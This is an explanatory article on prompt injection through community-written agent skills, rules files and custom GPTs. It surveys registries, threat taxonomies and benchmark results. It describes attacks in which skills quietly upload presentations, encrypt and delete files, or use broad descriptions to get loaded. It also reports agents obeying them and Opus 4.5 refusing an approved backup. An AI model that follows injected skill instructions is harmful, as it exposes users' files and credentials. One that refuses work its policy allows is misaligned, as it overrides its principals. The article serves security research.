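# Security of third-party skills and rules files for AI agents: prompt injection in community-written instructions

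## What skills, rules files and custom GPTs are, and how an agent loads them

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model act on a computer. When the user types a request, the model chooses an action, such as opening a file, running a command or editing code. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next one. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google, GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor all work this way. OpenClaw, an open-source general assistant that went viral in early 2026, does too.

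People extend AI agents by writing instructions in ordinary language, and they share these instructions with others. An agent skill is a folder containing an instruction file named SKILL.md, and often some scripts, which an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A rules file sits in a code project or in an editor's settings and holds instructions that the agent reads in every session. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a third party has set up with its own instructions, files and connections to other services. In all three cases, the security problem is that the author is often a stranger to the person whose files and accounts the model can reach.

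Skills are the newest of the three. Anthropic introduced them in Claude Code and its other products in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025 (Anthropic, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*). The Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, now looks after the standard. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen products have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Codex. A skill written for one of these will usually load in the others with little or no change, which helps both honest authors and attackers.

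### Inside one skill

Anthropic's *Agent Skills* reference page uses a small, harmless skill for handling PDF files as its example. The skill's folder, pdf-processing, contains SKILL.md, which is the only required file, along with two other text files (FORMS.md, a guide to filling in forms, and REFERENCE.md, a longer technical reference) and a subfolder with a short Python program, fill_form.py.

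SKILL.md has a header followed by a body. The header contains labelled fields, and Anthropic requires a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters. The description must say what the skill does and when to use it. Here it lists extracting text and tables, filling forms and merging documents, for use when the user mentions PDFs. The body here contains a few lines of sample Python for extracting a document's text, and a pointer to FORMS.md for form-filling.

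The body has no set grammar, so an author can include commands, advice, warnings or a long procedure. Li and colleagues point out that no mechanism checks whether the body matches the description.

Many skills are simpler than this one. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three registries, the public sites where people find and install skills. Only 11.8% to 15.7% of the skills from GitHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory contained scripts, compared with 44.1% of those from ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw. Most skills therefore contain only text, so a check that looks only for bad code has nothing to examine in them.

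### Loading in stages

A language model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it receives at each step. Full instructions for forty skills would take up space needed for the user's task. To avoid this, Anthropic loads each skill in stages, a design it calls progressive disclosure.

When the agent starts, it copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the conversation. Each skill adds about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These descriptions are part of the model's input whatever the user asks.

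Suppose the user asks for a summary of a PDF. The model compares the request with the skill descriptions, judges that pdf-processing fits, and runs a shell command that prints SKILL.md. The body, typically under 5,000 tokens, enters the context window only at this point. Li and colleagues write the matching step as a function r(q, m), which equals 1 when the model judges that a skill with name and description m is relevant to request q, and 0 otherwise. The model makes this judgment by reading q and m, not by consulting a lookup table. Because the skill's author writes m, they have considerable influence over when the skill is loaded, and an overly broad description can cause it to load during tasks where the user never expected it.

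The next step depends on the task. A summary does not involve filling in a form, so the model does not open FORMS.md, and the file takes up no context. If the user had asked for a completed form, the model would have read FORMS.md into context and perhaps run fill_form.py. The agent runs scripts through the shell, so the model receives a script's output, such as a line reporting that validation passed, without loading its code into the context window.

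Anthropic presents running a script without reading its code as more efficient, and it is. But it also means that a model can act on the script's result without having seen what the script did. This is only the default, since the model can open a script like any other file, and Anthropic advises authors to make clear whether they want a script run or read.

Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes some behaviour specific to Claude Code. Users can start a skill by typing its name after a slash, and an author can hide the skill's description from the model so that this is the only way to start it. Once the skill's body has loaded, it stays in the conversation for the rest of the session. If Claude Code has to summarise a long conversation, it re-attaches the first 5,000 tokens of each skill used, starting with the most recent, up to 25,000 tokens in total. An instruction loaded for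 a PDF task in the morning can therefore still be in the model's context during an unrelated task in the afternoon.

Claude Code also lets an author bypass the staged scheme by marking a command in the body of a skill. Claude Code runs the command and replaces it with its output before the model receives the text. For example, a skill in the documentation for summarising code changes uses such a command to fetch the current list of changes. The model does not decide whether the command runs and receives only the output. Administrators can turn the feature off, and it does not work in the claude.ai chat or through Anthropic's API.

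### Whose privileges the scripts use

On a developer's own machine, a skill's script runs with the user's privileges, and in Claude Code it has the same network access as any other program on the computer. It can therefore generally open any file the user can open and send data anywhere the user can. An optional allowed-tools field in the skill's header lets the agent use the listed tools without asking for approval during the turn in which the skill starts.

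Other products restrict skills more. Skills that run through Anthropic's API sit in a container with no network access and cannot install more software, while on claude.ai the user's or administrator's settings determine whether a skill gets full, partial or no network access. The open standard leaves these choices to each product. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that claims about isolation and permissions apply only to a particular deployment, since the same SKILL.md may run in a sandbox in one deployment and with full access to the host in another.

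### Rules files and custom GPTs

A rules file loads all at once rather than in stages. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md when a session starts, and the text applies to whatever the user then does in the project. Cursor keeps its rules in the .cursor/rules folder. A shared format, AGENTS.md, works across Codex, Cursor, Windsurf, Gemini CLI and Copilot, according to *Claude Code skill integrations*, a page from the skill registry ClaudSkills. Anthropic suggests moving material from CLAUDE.md into a skill once it has grown from a fact into a procedure, because the rules file takes up context in every session, while the skill's body takes it up only when someone uses the skill.

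A rules file gives an attacker an advantage over a skill because it is present from the first message, whereas a skill loads only when a request matches it. Li and colleagues note that a skill that can write to the disk can also edit AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the altered text then affects sessions in which the skill never loads.

Custom GPTs grew out of ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023. Plugin developers had to supply a machine-readable list of permitted operations and pass a review. The model could call only those operations, and the code ran on the developer's server. Few people used plugins. OpenAI shut them down on 9 April 2024 and pointed developers towards custom GPTs, which an author can set up largely in prose.

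A custom GPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so it does not start programs on the user's computer the way a skill in Claude Code can. It can put at risk only the text the user types, the files the user uploads, and any accounts or services the user connects. However, the user does not download a folder and so has nothing to inspect.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions against its user's wishes. It works because the model receives everything in its context window as text, and the skill format does not separate instructions the user wants followed from material the model should only read.

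In direct injection, the skill's own text contains the hostile instruction. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the user's file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. The skill's folder needs no malicious program, because the agent can already send files.

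In indirect injection, a benign skill fetches outside content that contains hostile text. For example, if the PDF skill downloads a web document containing instructions addressed to the agent, the extracted text enters the context window alongside the user's request. Anthropic warns that skills which fetch data from outside addresses are particularly risky for this reason, and that a trustworthy skill can become unsafe when something it depends on changes.

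Yang and colleagues distinguish an instruction channel, where the harm lies in text for the model to follow, from a code channel, where it lies in a program that the agent runs. The code channel only requires the model to obey "run this script", an instruction that looks the same in a good skill and a bad one.

### How a skill reaches a user

Registries either host skill files themselves or index files stored elsewhere, mostly on GitHub. ClawHub is the main example of a hosting registry, and its listings also show version histories, download counts and security scan results. skills.sh is an indexing registry. Its installer fetches a skill from the author's repository and sets it up for the agents that skills.sh lists, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf and Gemini. SkillsMP, another index, gathers skills from public repositories without a mandatory security review.

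The operator of an index does not control the files that the index lists. When Holzbauer and colleagues tried to download the skills listed in the indexes, 21,800 were no longer in their repositories.

Users can also install skills from any repository without going through a registry, sometimes without intending to. A developer who copies a project from GitHub also gets the skills in its .claude/skills folder, and Claude Code finds them when it starts in that project.

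Companies also publish their own collections. *@skills* (2026) lists 138 skills from AWS, 92 from Google, 70 from the search company Elastic and 379 in Anthropic's official plugin collections. A plugin is a bundle that can contain several skills and other components. On 6 August 2026, GitHub, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, published a common plugin format, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). The format packages skills with MCP servers, programs that connect an agent to outside tools and data, so one installation can add both the instructions and the connection they use.

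The registry counts were made on different dates and count different things. The table draws on the studies above and on two others. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) uses snapshots of ClawHub, and *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a crawl of SkillsMP from the format's first months.

| Registry | Kind | Size | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Hosting | 18,412 skills | 9 March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
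| ClawHub | Hosting | 65,175 public listings | 22 June 2026 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | Hosting | 68,096 public listings | 14 July 2026 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | Hosting | 85,130 skills crawled | 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
| skills.sh | Indexing | 86,800 skills | 9 March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| SkillsDirectory | Indexing | 36,109 skills | 9 March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
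| SkillsMP | Indexing | 15,082 skills crawled | December 2025 | Liu and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | Indexing | Over 4 million skill files | 2026 | Yang and colleagues |

ClawHub grew fastest in the spring. Of the listings visible in June, 63.25% dated from March and April, and between the June and July snapshots the net gain had dropped to roughly 130 a day. Early growth is less certain. Xiong and Zhang estimate retrospectively that ClawHub had 33,399 listings on 20 March, eleven days after the count of 18,412. Growth alone would have required nearly 1,400 new listings a day, about twice the March and April average among listings that were still there in June. This could have happened, since March was the peak month, but different rules for what counts as a listing probably explain part of the gap.

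The SkillsMP figure needs more caution because it counts files, and the same skill often appears in several places. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded 296,389 skills from their four sources and removed about a fifth as duplicates. Some GitHub repositories exist mainly to re-host other people's work, and the two largest of these supplied 21% of the 56,245 skills sampled for *@skills*. Downloads are also unevenly distributed. On ClawHub in June 2026, the most popular tenth of skills accounted for 46.93% of all downloads.

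## Why instruction files are harder to vet than code packages

Programmers have long installed code from strangers, mostly as packages from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A package usually comes with documentation, which the computer doesn't execute. If a README file contained the sentence "after every change, send the document to this address", installing the package would not cause anything to be sent. Someone checking the package for malware could therefore skip the README and read the code.

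A sentence in a SKILL.md file is a step that the agent may carry out. Nesbitt (2026), in *skills registry threat models*, calls this the structural difference from packages, because a skill delivers both code and instructions that join the agent's prompt. Package documentation can increasingly influence agents too, because coding agents read it. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) mentions successful attacks through injections in code documentation. But unlike a package, which can work without anyone reading its documentation, a skill works only if the model reads its instructions.

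### Why wording does not give an injection away

Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type part of a database command into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed-in values separately, so the database never treats a value as part of the command. Li and colleagues point out that skills have no equivalent, and that their instructions and fetched text reach the model together.

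Researchers have tried to build a similar separation for language models by putting special markers around outside material or by training models to ignore instructions in sections reserved for data. These methods look for instructions where only data belongs. A skill consists of instructions, so Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) argue in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* that such defences cannot, by definition, apply to it. Stricter designs work out the agent's actions from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. According to *Skill-Inject*, these designs also fail, because a skill exists to supply steps that the user's request leaves out.

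This argument is about direct injection. When a benign skill fetches a web page, the agent's software can still treat the page as untrusted, and Li and colleagues consider injection through such pages easier to address.

For direct injection, a reviewer needs a standard for judging whether an instruction is bad. One possible standard is the skill's stated purpose. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), a report from the security firm Snyk, defines prompt injection in a skill as hidden or deceptive instructions outside that purpose. This works well for a weather skill that reads password files, but less well when the attacker has planned for it, because the attacker also writes the description. A skill that steals presentations can claim to edit and back up presentations, and uploading them then falls within its stated purpose.

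Whether an instruction is harmful can also depend on what the user allows. Schmotz and colleagues built a benchmark that includes 41 injections that are harmful only in some contexts, and wrote two security policies for each. In one example, a skill tells the agent to back up edited files to a central server. The first policy approves such backups, so the agent should comply. The second forbids transfers to unapproved destinations, so complying is a security failure. The skill file is the same in both cases, so nobody could label it correctly by reading it alone.

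Some instructions are much easier to judge. The benchmark contains 30 other injections that an agent should never follow. One of them, presented as a data-security guideline in a Python skill, has the agent encrypt the user's documents, send the passwords away and delete the originals. A careful reader would recognize that as malicious without knowing anything about the user.

### The same theft as a script and as a sentence

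The backup example exists in two published versions. Both add the theft to a skill for editing PowerPoint files.

The *Skill-Inject* version steals the document through an instruction in ordinary language. The instruction follows design advice, such as matching the colours to the content, and tells the agent to send a copy of the document to "our central server" after any change. It includes a line of sample code for the upload, but an agent that can already run commands hardly needs it.

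*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that uses a script. After the step that packs the finished presentation, SKILL.md has a step marked mandatory, which runs a bundled backup script on the file. The script opens the presentation, sends it to a fixed outside address and prints the server's reply. Zhao and colleagues say they came across this skill while analysing real-world skills, but they cite a GitHub repository named promptinject-agent-skills, so it is probably a research demonstration.

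A code analyser traces how data moves through a program, so it can follow the presentation from the disk into the script's network request to a particular address. That trace fully describes what the script does but does not establish theft, because an honest backup tool does the same thing. Zhao and colleagues note that treating every script that sends data outside as malicious would also catch legitimate skills. Reading only SKILL.md does not help much either, because the backup looks routine there.

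When the instruction is written as a sentence, the analyser has no program to trace, so it reports no problem. A user could easily mistake this for evidence that the skill is safe. A search for web addresses would find the server's address, but legitimate skills contain web addresses too.

Zhao and colleagues try to close this gap by translating the instructions into a form an analyser can process. A language model first separates steps that do something from explanation and formatting advice, then rewrites each active step as one or more statements of the form v = f(a₁, …, aₖ), where f comes from a short fixed list of operations, the a's are its inputs and v is its result. For example, an instruction to read a private key and upload it becomes v₀ = read_file(key) followed by http_post(address, v₀). Since v₀ appears in both statements, the analyser can follow the key from the disk to the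 network. The system combines these statements with a similar representation of the bundled scripts, then uses fixed rules to search for dangerous paths.

The researchers tested the translation on steps from 400 randomly chosen ClawHub skills. With five different language models, 92.5% to 94.5% of the steps were translated correctly. These are good results for single steps, but if errors occurred independently, a ten-step skill would be translated without a mistake only about half the time. Accuracy could also be lower on malicious skills, because an attacker might try to confuse the translator, which most authors in a random sample are not doing.

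Even a perfect translation would only make the sentence as clear as the script. The analyser would show that the presentation leaves the computer, but someone would still have to find out whether the user wanted that.

### One file can produce different behaviour

A script run twice with the same inputs on the same machine will normally do the same thing. A skill's text has an effect only when a model interprets it, and models respond differently to the same text.

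In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how several models responded to a direct request to download a program and then run it, a malware-like sequence that the skills made possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed both steps in 36 of 39 trials and only the download in the other three. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. A registry that tested only with Sonnet 4.6 would therefore have seen no harmful action.

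However, when the researchers kept the request fixed and changed only the installed skills, the models complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. The experiment is good evidence that models differ in how readily they obey a suspicious request, but much weaker evidence that the skills caused them to comply.

Skills that are safe individually can also create risks when installed together. Wang and colleagues called a skill individually safe if its abilities matched none of ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and also sending data out. Of 1,520 ClawHub skills, 651 passed this test, giving 211,575 possible pairs. In 22.25% of those pairs, the two skills together matched at least one forbidden combination. After a person checked a sample of 200 matches, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).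 Checking skills one at a time would miss these risks. The findings are less relevant to an agent with a shell and an open network connection, which can read and send files whatever skills the user installs.

Skills can also affect each other through their outputs. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes an agent that carries the output of one skill into the next and relies on it as evidence. An attacker can exploit this to cause harm even if each skill behaves acceptably alone.

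A skill's effects also depend on the conversation. The agent follows the backup instruction only when the user edits a presentation, and this does serious damage only if the presentation contains something private. Li and colleagues conclude that inspecting a skill cannot reveal everything it might lead an agent to do across all possible requests. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, recommends evaluating how an agent behaves with a skill instead of using deterministic tests, as programmers do for code. These evaluations can cover only some of the possible models and requests.

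### How skills compare with other extensions

Liu and colleagues compare skills with four older ways of extending software. The ratings are their own judgments and not measurements.

| Property | Browser extensions | Editor plugins | npm packages | MCP servers | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | In a sandbox | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Loading | While running | At installation | At installation | While running | While running |
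| Vetting | Moderate | Moderate | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Autonomy | None | Low, rising in AI editors | None | Varies | High |
| What an attack can reach | Web pages, network | Files, network | Build process | Files, network, model | Files, network, model |

In the table, skills do not stand out on code execution or vetting. They differ from MCP servers only in autonomy, where the ratings are "varies" and "high". The table also understates the risk of npm packages, which can run an installation script on the developer's machine, so an attack can reach more than the build process.

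Li and colleagues find larger differences when they compare skills with MCP and the old ChatGPT plugins on four properties determined by the format: how it conveys instructions, whether it separates instructions from data, whether it requires a binding list of capabilities, and how much authority one approval gives. Plugins had protection on all four, skills have it on none, and MCP falls in between. MCP tools take inputs of declared types, which limits what the model can ask for, but tool descriptions and results still reach the model as text.

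Skills are harder to review because the skill format does not require an author to list which files a skill reads or which addresses it contacts. Without that list, a reviewer who finds an upload cannot check whether the author declared it, and someone setting up a sandbox cannot tell what access the skill needs. Skills also lack a standard way to declare dependencies. According to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), a reviewer may have to look for them in the header, instructions and scripts.

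### Who might attack, and how

Liu and colleagues describe three kinds of adversary. A malicious author writes a harmful skill from the start. A supply-chain attacker takes over a good skill, for instance by stealing its maintainer's account. A negligent developer means no harm but asks for excessive permissions or writes insecure code. All three benefit from the consent gap, the difference between what users believe they approved and what the skill can do afterwards.

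A reviewer needs different evidence to identify a malicious author, a hijacked skill and a negligent developer. Reading the file may expose a malicious author, but a review of last month's version is little help if someone hijacked the skill yesterday. A negligent developer's mistake may look the same as deliberate harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner cannot reliably distinguish between malicious code, careless code and patterns that are merely dangerous, and they call all of them vulnerabilities.

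Li and colleagues classify the attacks themselves. Their taxonomy contains 19 scenarios in seven categories, arranged by stage of attack.

| Stage | Category | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the user and gaining trust | Supply-chain compromise | Look-alike names; inflated rankings; hijacked repositories; invented package names that attackers later register; copies that survive a takedown |
| | Consent abuse | Authority beyond the declared purpose; changes after installation; declared limits that some products ignore |
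| Attacking while the skill runs | Prompt injection | Direct; indirect |
| | Code execution | Malicious scripts; dependencies that later turn malicious; code fetched during use |
| | Data exfiltration | Stolen credentials; secrets in environment variables; copied source code |
| Lasting or spreading further | Persistence | Altered memory or rules files; altered settings |
| | Spread between agents | Hostile instructions passed to other agents |

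The effect of a skill's declared limits depends on the product. Claude Code uses the skill's allowed-tools field when it authorises tools, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, does not read it. A user who relies on the field may therefore have no protection.

Li and colleagues also rate how feasible it is to mitigate each of the 19 scenarios. They judge that nine have mitigations available within the present format and eight require changes to it. The only two they leave open are direct injection and copies that survive after a registry removes the original. These ratings give more reason for hope than the paper's general conclusion that incremental measures cannot address the most severe threats.

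### The case for treating skills like packages

Code packages share many of these problems. An npm package also runs with full privileges after minimal vetting, and may run code before the developer has read any of it. Nesbitt (2026) says in *package security problems for ai agents* that the trust problems of package registries, including compromised accounts and malicious uploads, "apply directly" to skills.

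Code analysis does not establish intent either. An analyser can trace the whole PowerPoint backup script, which is ordinary Python, but a reviewer still needs to know who owns the server and whether the user agreed to the upload. A package can also download more code after review, so it may become harmful without any change to its own files. A short page of English may even be easier for a person to check than a large program with many dependencies. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko reply that skill files can be long and refer to further files, which is true of some skills but not all.

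Ordinary security tools can also scan for the kind of attacks found so far, since all 76 skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed as malicious in February 2026 contained malicious code.

Established supply-chain rules would therefore help. Nesbitt writes that skill registries could record a cryptographic hash of every file, keep a lockfile of exact versions, delay new releases for a day or more, and prevent strangers from reusing deleted names. Li and colleagues advise companies to manage skills as they manage open-source dependencies, with an inventory, a review before installation, monitoring for changes and a plan for incidents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare today's registries to npm and PyPI in their early years, and see that history as a guide to what should come next.

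A skill can install packages from several registries, so it carries their risks as well as its own. There is no good reason to wait for a solution to prompt injection before recording hashes.

### Which differences are of kind and which of degree

ramimac.me's *Spooky Skills* calls skills "the hardest form of supply chain artifact." Much of the evidence for that view concerns differences of degree. Packages also have broad privileges, weak vetting, hijacked accounts and updates that arrive after review. Skills may be worse on some of these points, but better registries and a stricter format could improve them. The lack of a standard dependency list is in the same group, because a future version of the format could require one.

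Some supposed differences between skills and code packages are even smaller. Li and colleagues warn that a signature shows who wrote a skill, not whether it is safe, but this is equally true of signed code. Skills can be harmful in combination, but so can Android apps, which can leak permissions to one another. Wang and colleagues borrowed their pairwise method from research on that problem. The new element is that a language model decides how two skills interact, whereas Android's operating system follows fixed rules.

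Skills differ in kind from code packages because they have no boundary between instructions and data. A reviewer therefore can't separate the text that runs from the text that explains, as they could in a package. MCP servers share part of this problem because their descriptions and results also reach the model as text. The kind of translation Zhao and colleagues propose makes the instructions easier to analyse, but it relies on a language model, which can misread them.

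Skills also differ in kind from code packages because a skill's text does not determine what the agent will do. Code can behave differently on different machines too, but the programming language defines what each instruction means, and there is no comparable definition for a sentence in SKILL.md. A hash can prove that a user has exactly the file that a reviewer approved. But if the reviewer tested it with Sonnet 4.6 and the user runs Haiku 4.5, the agent may do something the reviewer never saw, even though the hash matches.

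## Experiments on whether agents obey malicious skills

To test whether an agent obeys a malicious skill, researchers add a hostile instruction to a working skill, install the skill in the agent and give the agent an ordinary task that calls for it. They then check whether the agent carried out the added instruction. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it did.

This rate covers only the last part of the route to a real victim. A user has to install the skill, a later request has to trigger it, and the agent has to obey the hostile part:

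P(harm) = P(installed) × P(triggered | installed) × P(obeyed | triggered)

In the experiments, the researchers install the skill themselves and choose tasks that trigger it, so the first two factors are close to 1. A 60% success rate does not mean that 60% of users are at risk, and these experiments cannot estimate how many people install malicious skills.

Whether an attack succeeds can depend heavily on what the user asks the agent to do. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), which covers hostile files in code repositories rather than skills, reports separately how often agents read the planted file and how often the attack succeeded once they had. In all four combinations of agent and model, attacks succeeded most often, and agents raised the fewest alerts, when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests.

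### The first demonstration

Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko published the first demonstration on 24 October 2025, in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*. They modified Anthropic's skill for editing PowerPoint files by adding the backup script described earlier, which uploads the user's presentation. Zhao and colleagues cite the demonstration's code repository, so their example almost certainly comes from it and not from a real attack.

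The researchers asked Claude Code to change one slide. It asked for permission once to use the skill and twice to run Python commands. For the commands, the researchers chose the option to allow the action and not ask again. When the agent reached the backup step, it ran the script without asking, because the earlier approval also covered this command. Its closing summary described the upload as a backup.

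The same skill failed at first on Claude's website because the environment allowed connections only to sites that distribute software packages. The researchers then changed the attack so that Claude's answer contained a link with a password from the last slide in its address. A user who clicked the link would send the password to the attacker, because the network restriction did not apply to the user's own browser.

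The paper gives no success rates, and its text does not name the Claude model. The researchers acknowledge that the attack on Claude Code also depends on two assumptions: the user does not read every line of the skill and its scripts, and the user chooses not to be asked again. Both are plausible, but a demonstration can only show that the attack is possible.

### The Skill-Inject benchmark

In February 2026, Schmotz and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark, Skill-Inject. It has 202 test cases built on 23 skills, and each case pairs one injection with one ordinary user task. Of these, 76 use always-harmful injections, such as an instruction to send phishing emails to every contact. The other 126 use context-dependent injections, such as the PowerPoint backup.

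Each test ran in an isolated container. A language model then examined the agent's answer, the files it left behind and a log of its shell commands. The model judged separately whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had carried out the injected instruction.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. "Warning" means the agent's standing instructions prohibited the action, and "permission" means they approved it. A dash means the paper lists no figure.

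| Agent | Model | Context-dependent, no policy | Context-dependent, warning | Context-dependent, permission | Always harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 | – |
| Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6 | 45.3 | 74.8 | 68.3 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7 | 25.9 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | 30.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 | 18.3 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 30.9 | 46.3 |
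| Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | 26.6 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 15.9 |
| Claude Code | Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 41.0 | 58.3 | – |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7 | 33.1 | 57.6 | – |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6 | 56.8 | 85.6 | 62.2 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 42.4 | 68.3 | 42.7 |

The context-dependent results come from 139 cases and the always-harmful results from 82, slightly more than in the benchmark's summary. The paper's text also gives a range of 41% to 79% for the no-policy condition, which conflicts with its detailed results. The figures here come from the detailed results.

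Without a policy, a successful attack in the ambiguous cases isn't always clearly a failure of the agent, since some companies do want automatic backups. That explanation doesn't apply to the always-harmful cases, yet Gemini 3 Flash obeyed in 62.2% of them. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini obeyed more often in these cases than in the ambiguous ones, but the two sets use different injections, so the comparison doesn't show that either model prefers harmful instructions. The results do show that a model can follow an instruction that a careful human reader would recognize as plainly malicious.

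A low attack success rate can reflect limited ability rather than caution. The researchers also tested GPT-4, which had the lowest rate of all, but its context window was too short for many of the skill files, so it missed both the injections and the instructions it needed for the task. Haiku 4.5 completed only 64.8% of the users' tasks in the no-policy condition, the lowest share among the models in the table. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 completed 96.1%, which makes their resistance to the injections more impressive.

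These completion figures exclude cases where a successful attack makes the user's task impossible. According to *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026), an attack can destroy the files needed to judge the task in 39 of the 139 cases. In one case, the agent adds a slide as requested and then deletes the presentation.

### Warnings and permissions

Warnings lowered the attack success rate for ten of the eleven models. The rate fell from 30.2% to 6.5% for GPT-5.2, but only from 46.0% to 42.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which obeyed slightly more often with a warning.

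Schmotz and colleagues wrote a separate policy for each injection, so the warning always concerned the kind of action that the injection requested. This gave warnings an advantage they would lack in practice, because a company writing one policy for all its skills could not anticipate every attack so closely.

Every policy in the test also began with the same text, which told the agent that some of the actions described below might seem ambiguous but were necessary. This text makes sense before a permission but is confusing before a prohibition, so a clearer warning might have worked better.

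The Permissions condition tested for the opposite mistake, refusing an approved action. The Gemini models obeyed more often there, but Opus 4.5's rate of obeying fell from 26.6% to 1.4%. In one run, Opus 4.5 set up a code repository as the user asked, but refused the approved backup step and described the policy itself as malicious. The researchers tried several other wordings around the policy, but could not reliably change this behavior.

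This suspicion protects users against an attacker who has altered the agent's standing instructions. But it also means that a company could not get Opus 4.5 to make backups it wanted, because a policy can separate good instructions from bad ones only if the model treats the policy as genuine.

### How the form of the attack changes the result

Schmotz and colleagues also compared hostile instructions written out in SKILL.md with instructions to run a script that contained the harmful part. Scripts succeeded more often, in 71.8% of context-dependent cases against 53.8% for text alone, and in 62.8% of always-harmful cases against 53.7%. The model often ran the script without opening it first, which is how skills normally use scripts.

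An attacker who also controls the skill's description has an advantage, because the description is always in the system prompt. Averaged over GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Opus 4.5, adding a sentence to the description raised the attack success rate from 26.1% to 43.7% with a warning present. The average was 46.8% with no warning and an unaltered description, so the added sentence cancelled most of the warning's benefit. In the 2025 demonstration, moving the injection between the description and the body made no difference, but this was observed in a few runs and no rate was measured.

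The researchers then tried each always-harmful injection at five points in the same skill file. Against Sonnet 4.5, 66.7% of the injections succeeded at least once, compared with 38.9% against GPT-5.2. Both figures are well above the models' single-attempt rates. Changing the user's task had no significant effect, though every task in the benchmark calls for the skill.

Attackers gained little from having five attempts against Opus 4.5. 19.4% of injections succeeded at least once in five tries, compared with a single-attempt rate of 15.9%. If every injection had a 15.9% chance at every position, about 58% would have succeeded at least once. The comparison is rough because the two measured rates come from different subsets of injections and different judges, but it suggests that Opus 4.5 reliably resisted most of the injections and was vulnerable to a few, which would make its remaining weaknesses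 easier to find and fix.

A skill's length alone did not determine how often its injection succeeded. The PowerPoint skill, with 253,002 characters, had a success rate of 45.4%, but a skill for publishing research papers, with 87,154 characters, had a rate of zero. The skills carried different injections, so ranking them by success rate would be unfair.

### Malicious instructions from public skills

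Injections written by researchers may work better or worse than those real attackers publish. In *SkillJect*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected malicious skills from public online sources and ran them in four agents. Only a small fraction of the hostile instructions produced the intended behaviour.

Jia and colleagues recorded an instruction as rejected if the agent used the skill but explicitly refused the malicious step, and as ignored if the agent used the skill and simply did not follow that step. The agents rejected or ignored most instructions.

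A refusal shows that the model recognised a problem, and it may prompt the user to remove the skill. When an agent merely ignores a malicious instruction, the user gets no warning, the skill stays installed, and the instruction might still work with another task or model. Jia and colleagues think that agents ignore malicious instructions when these have little to do with the skill's normal work or the current task, a weakness that an attacker could correct by making the instructions more relevant.

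These results are somewhat reassuring, but they cover only what the agents did, not people who read malicious setup instructions and follow them by hand. They also don't show how common malicious skills are, which is a question for registry audits.

Jia and colleagues also wrote undisguised malicious commands into skills, and none succeeded on any of the ten models they tested. This seems to contradict Skill-Inject, where text-only injections succeeded in more than half of the always-harmful cases. The results probably differ because Skill-Inject disguises its instructions. For example, it presents its ransomware instruction as a data-security guideline, and a model can accept that framing even though a careful person would not.

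The researchers then built a system that rewrites a malicious skill after each failure until the agent runs a script hidden in the skill. The table shows the system's success rates in Claude Code.

| Model | Planted script ran (%) | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2 | 100 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 94.7 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.8 | 100 |
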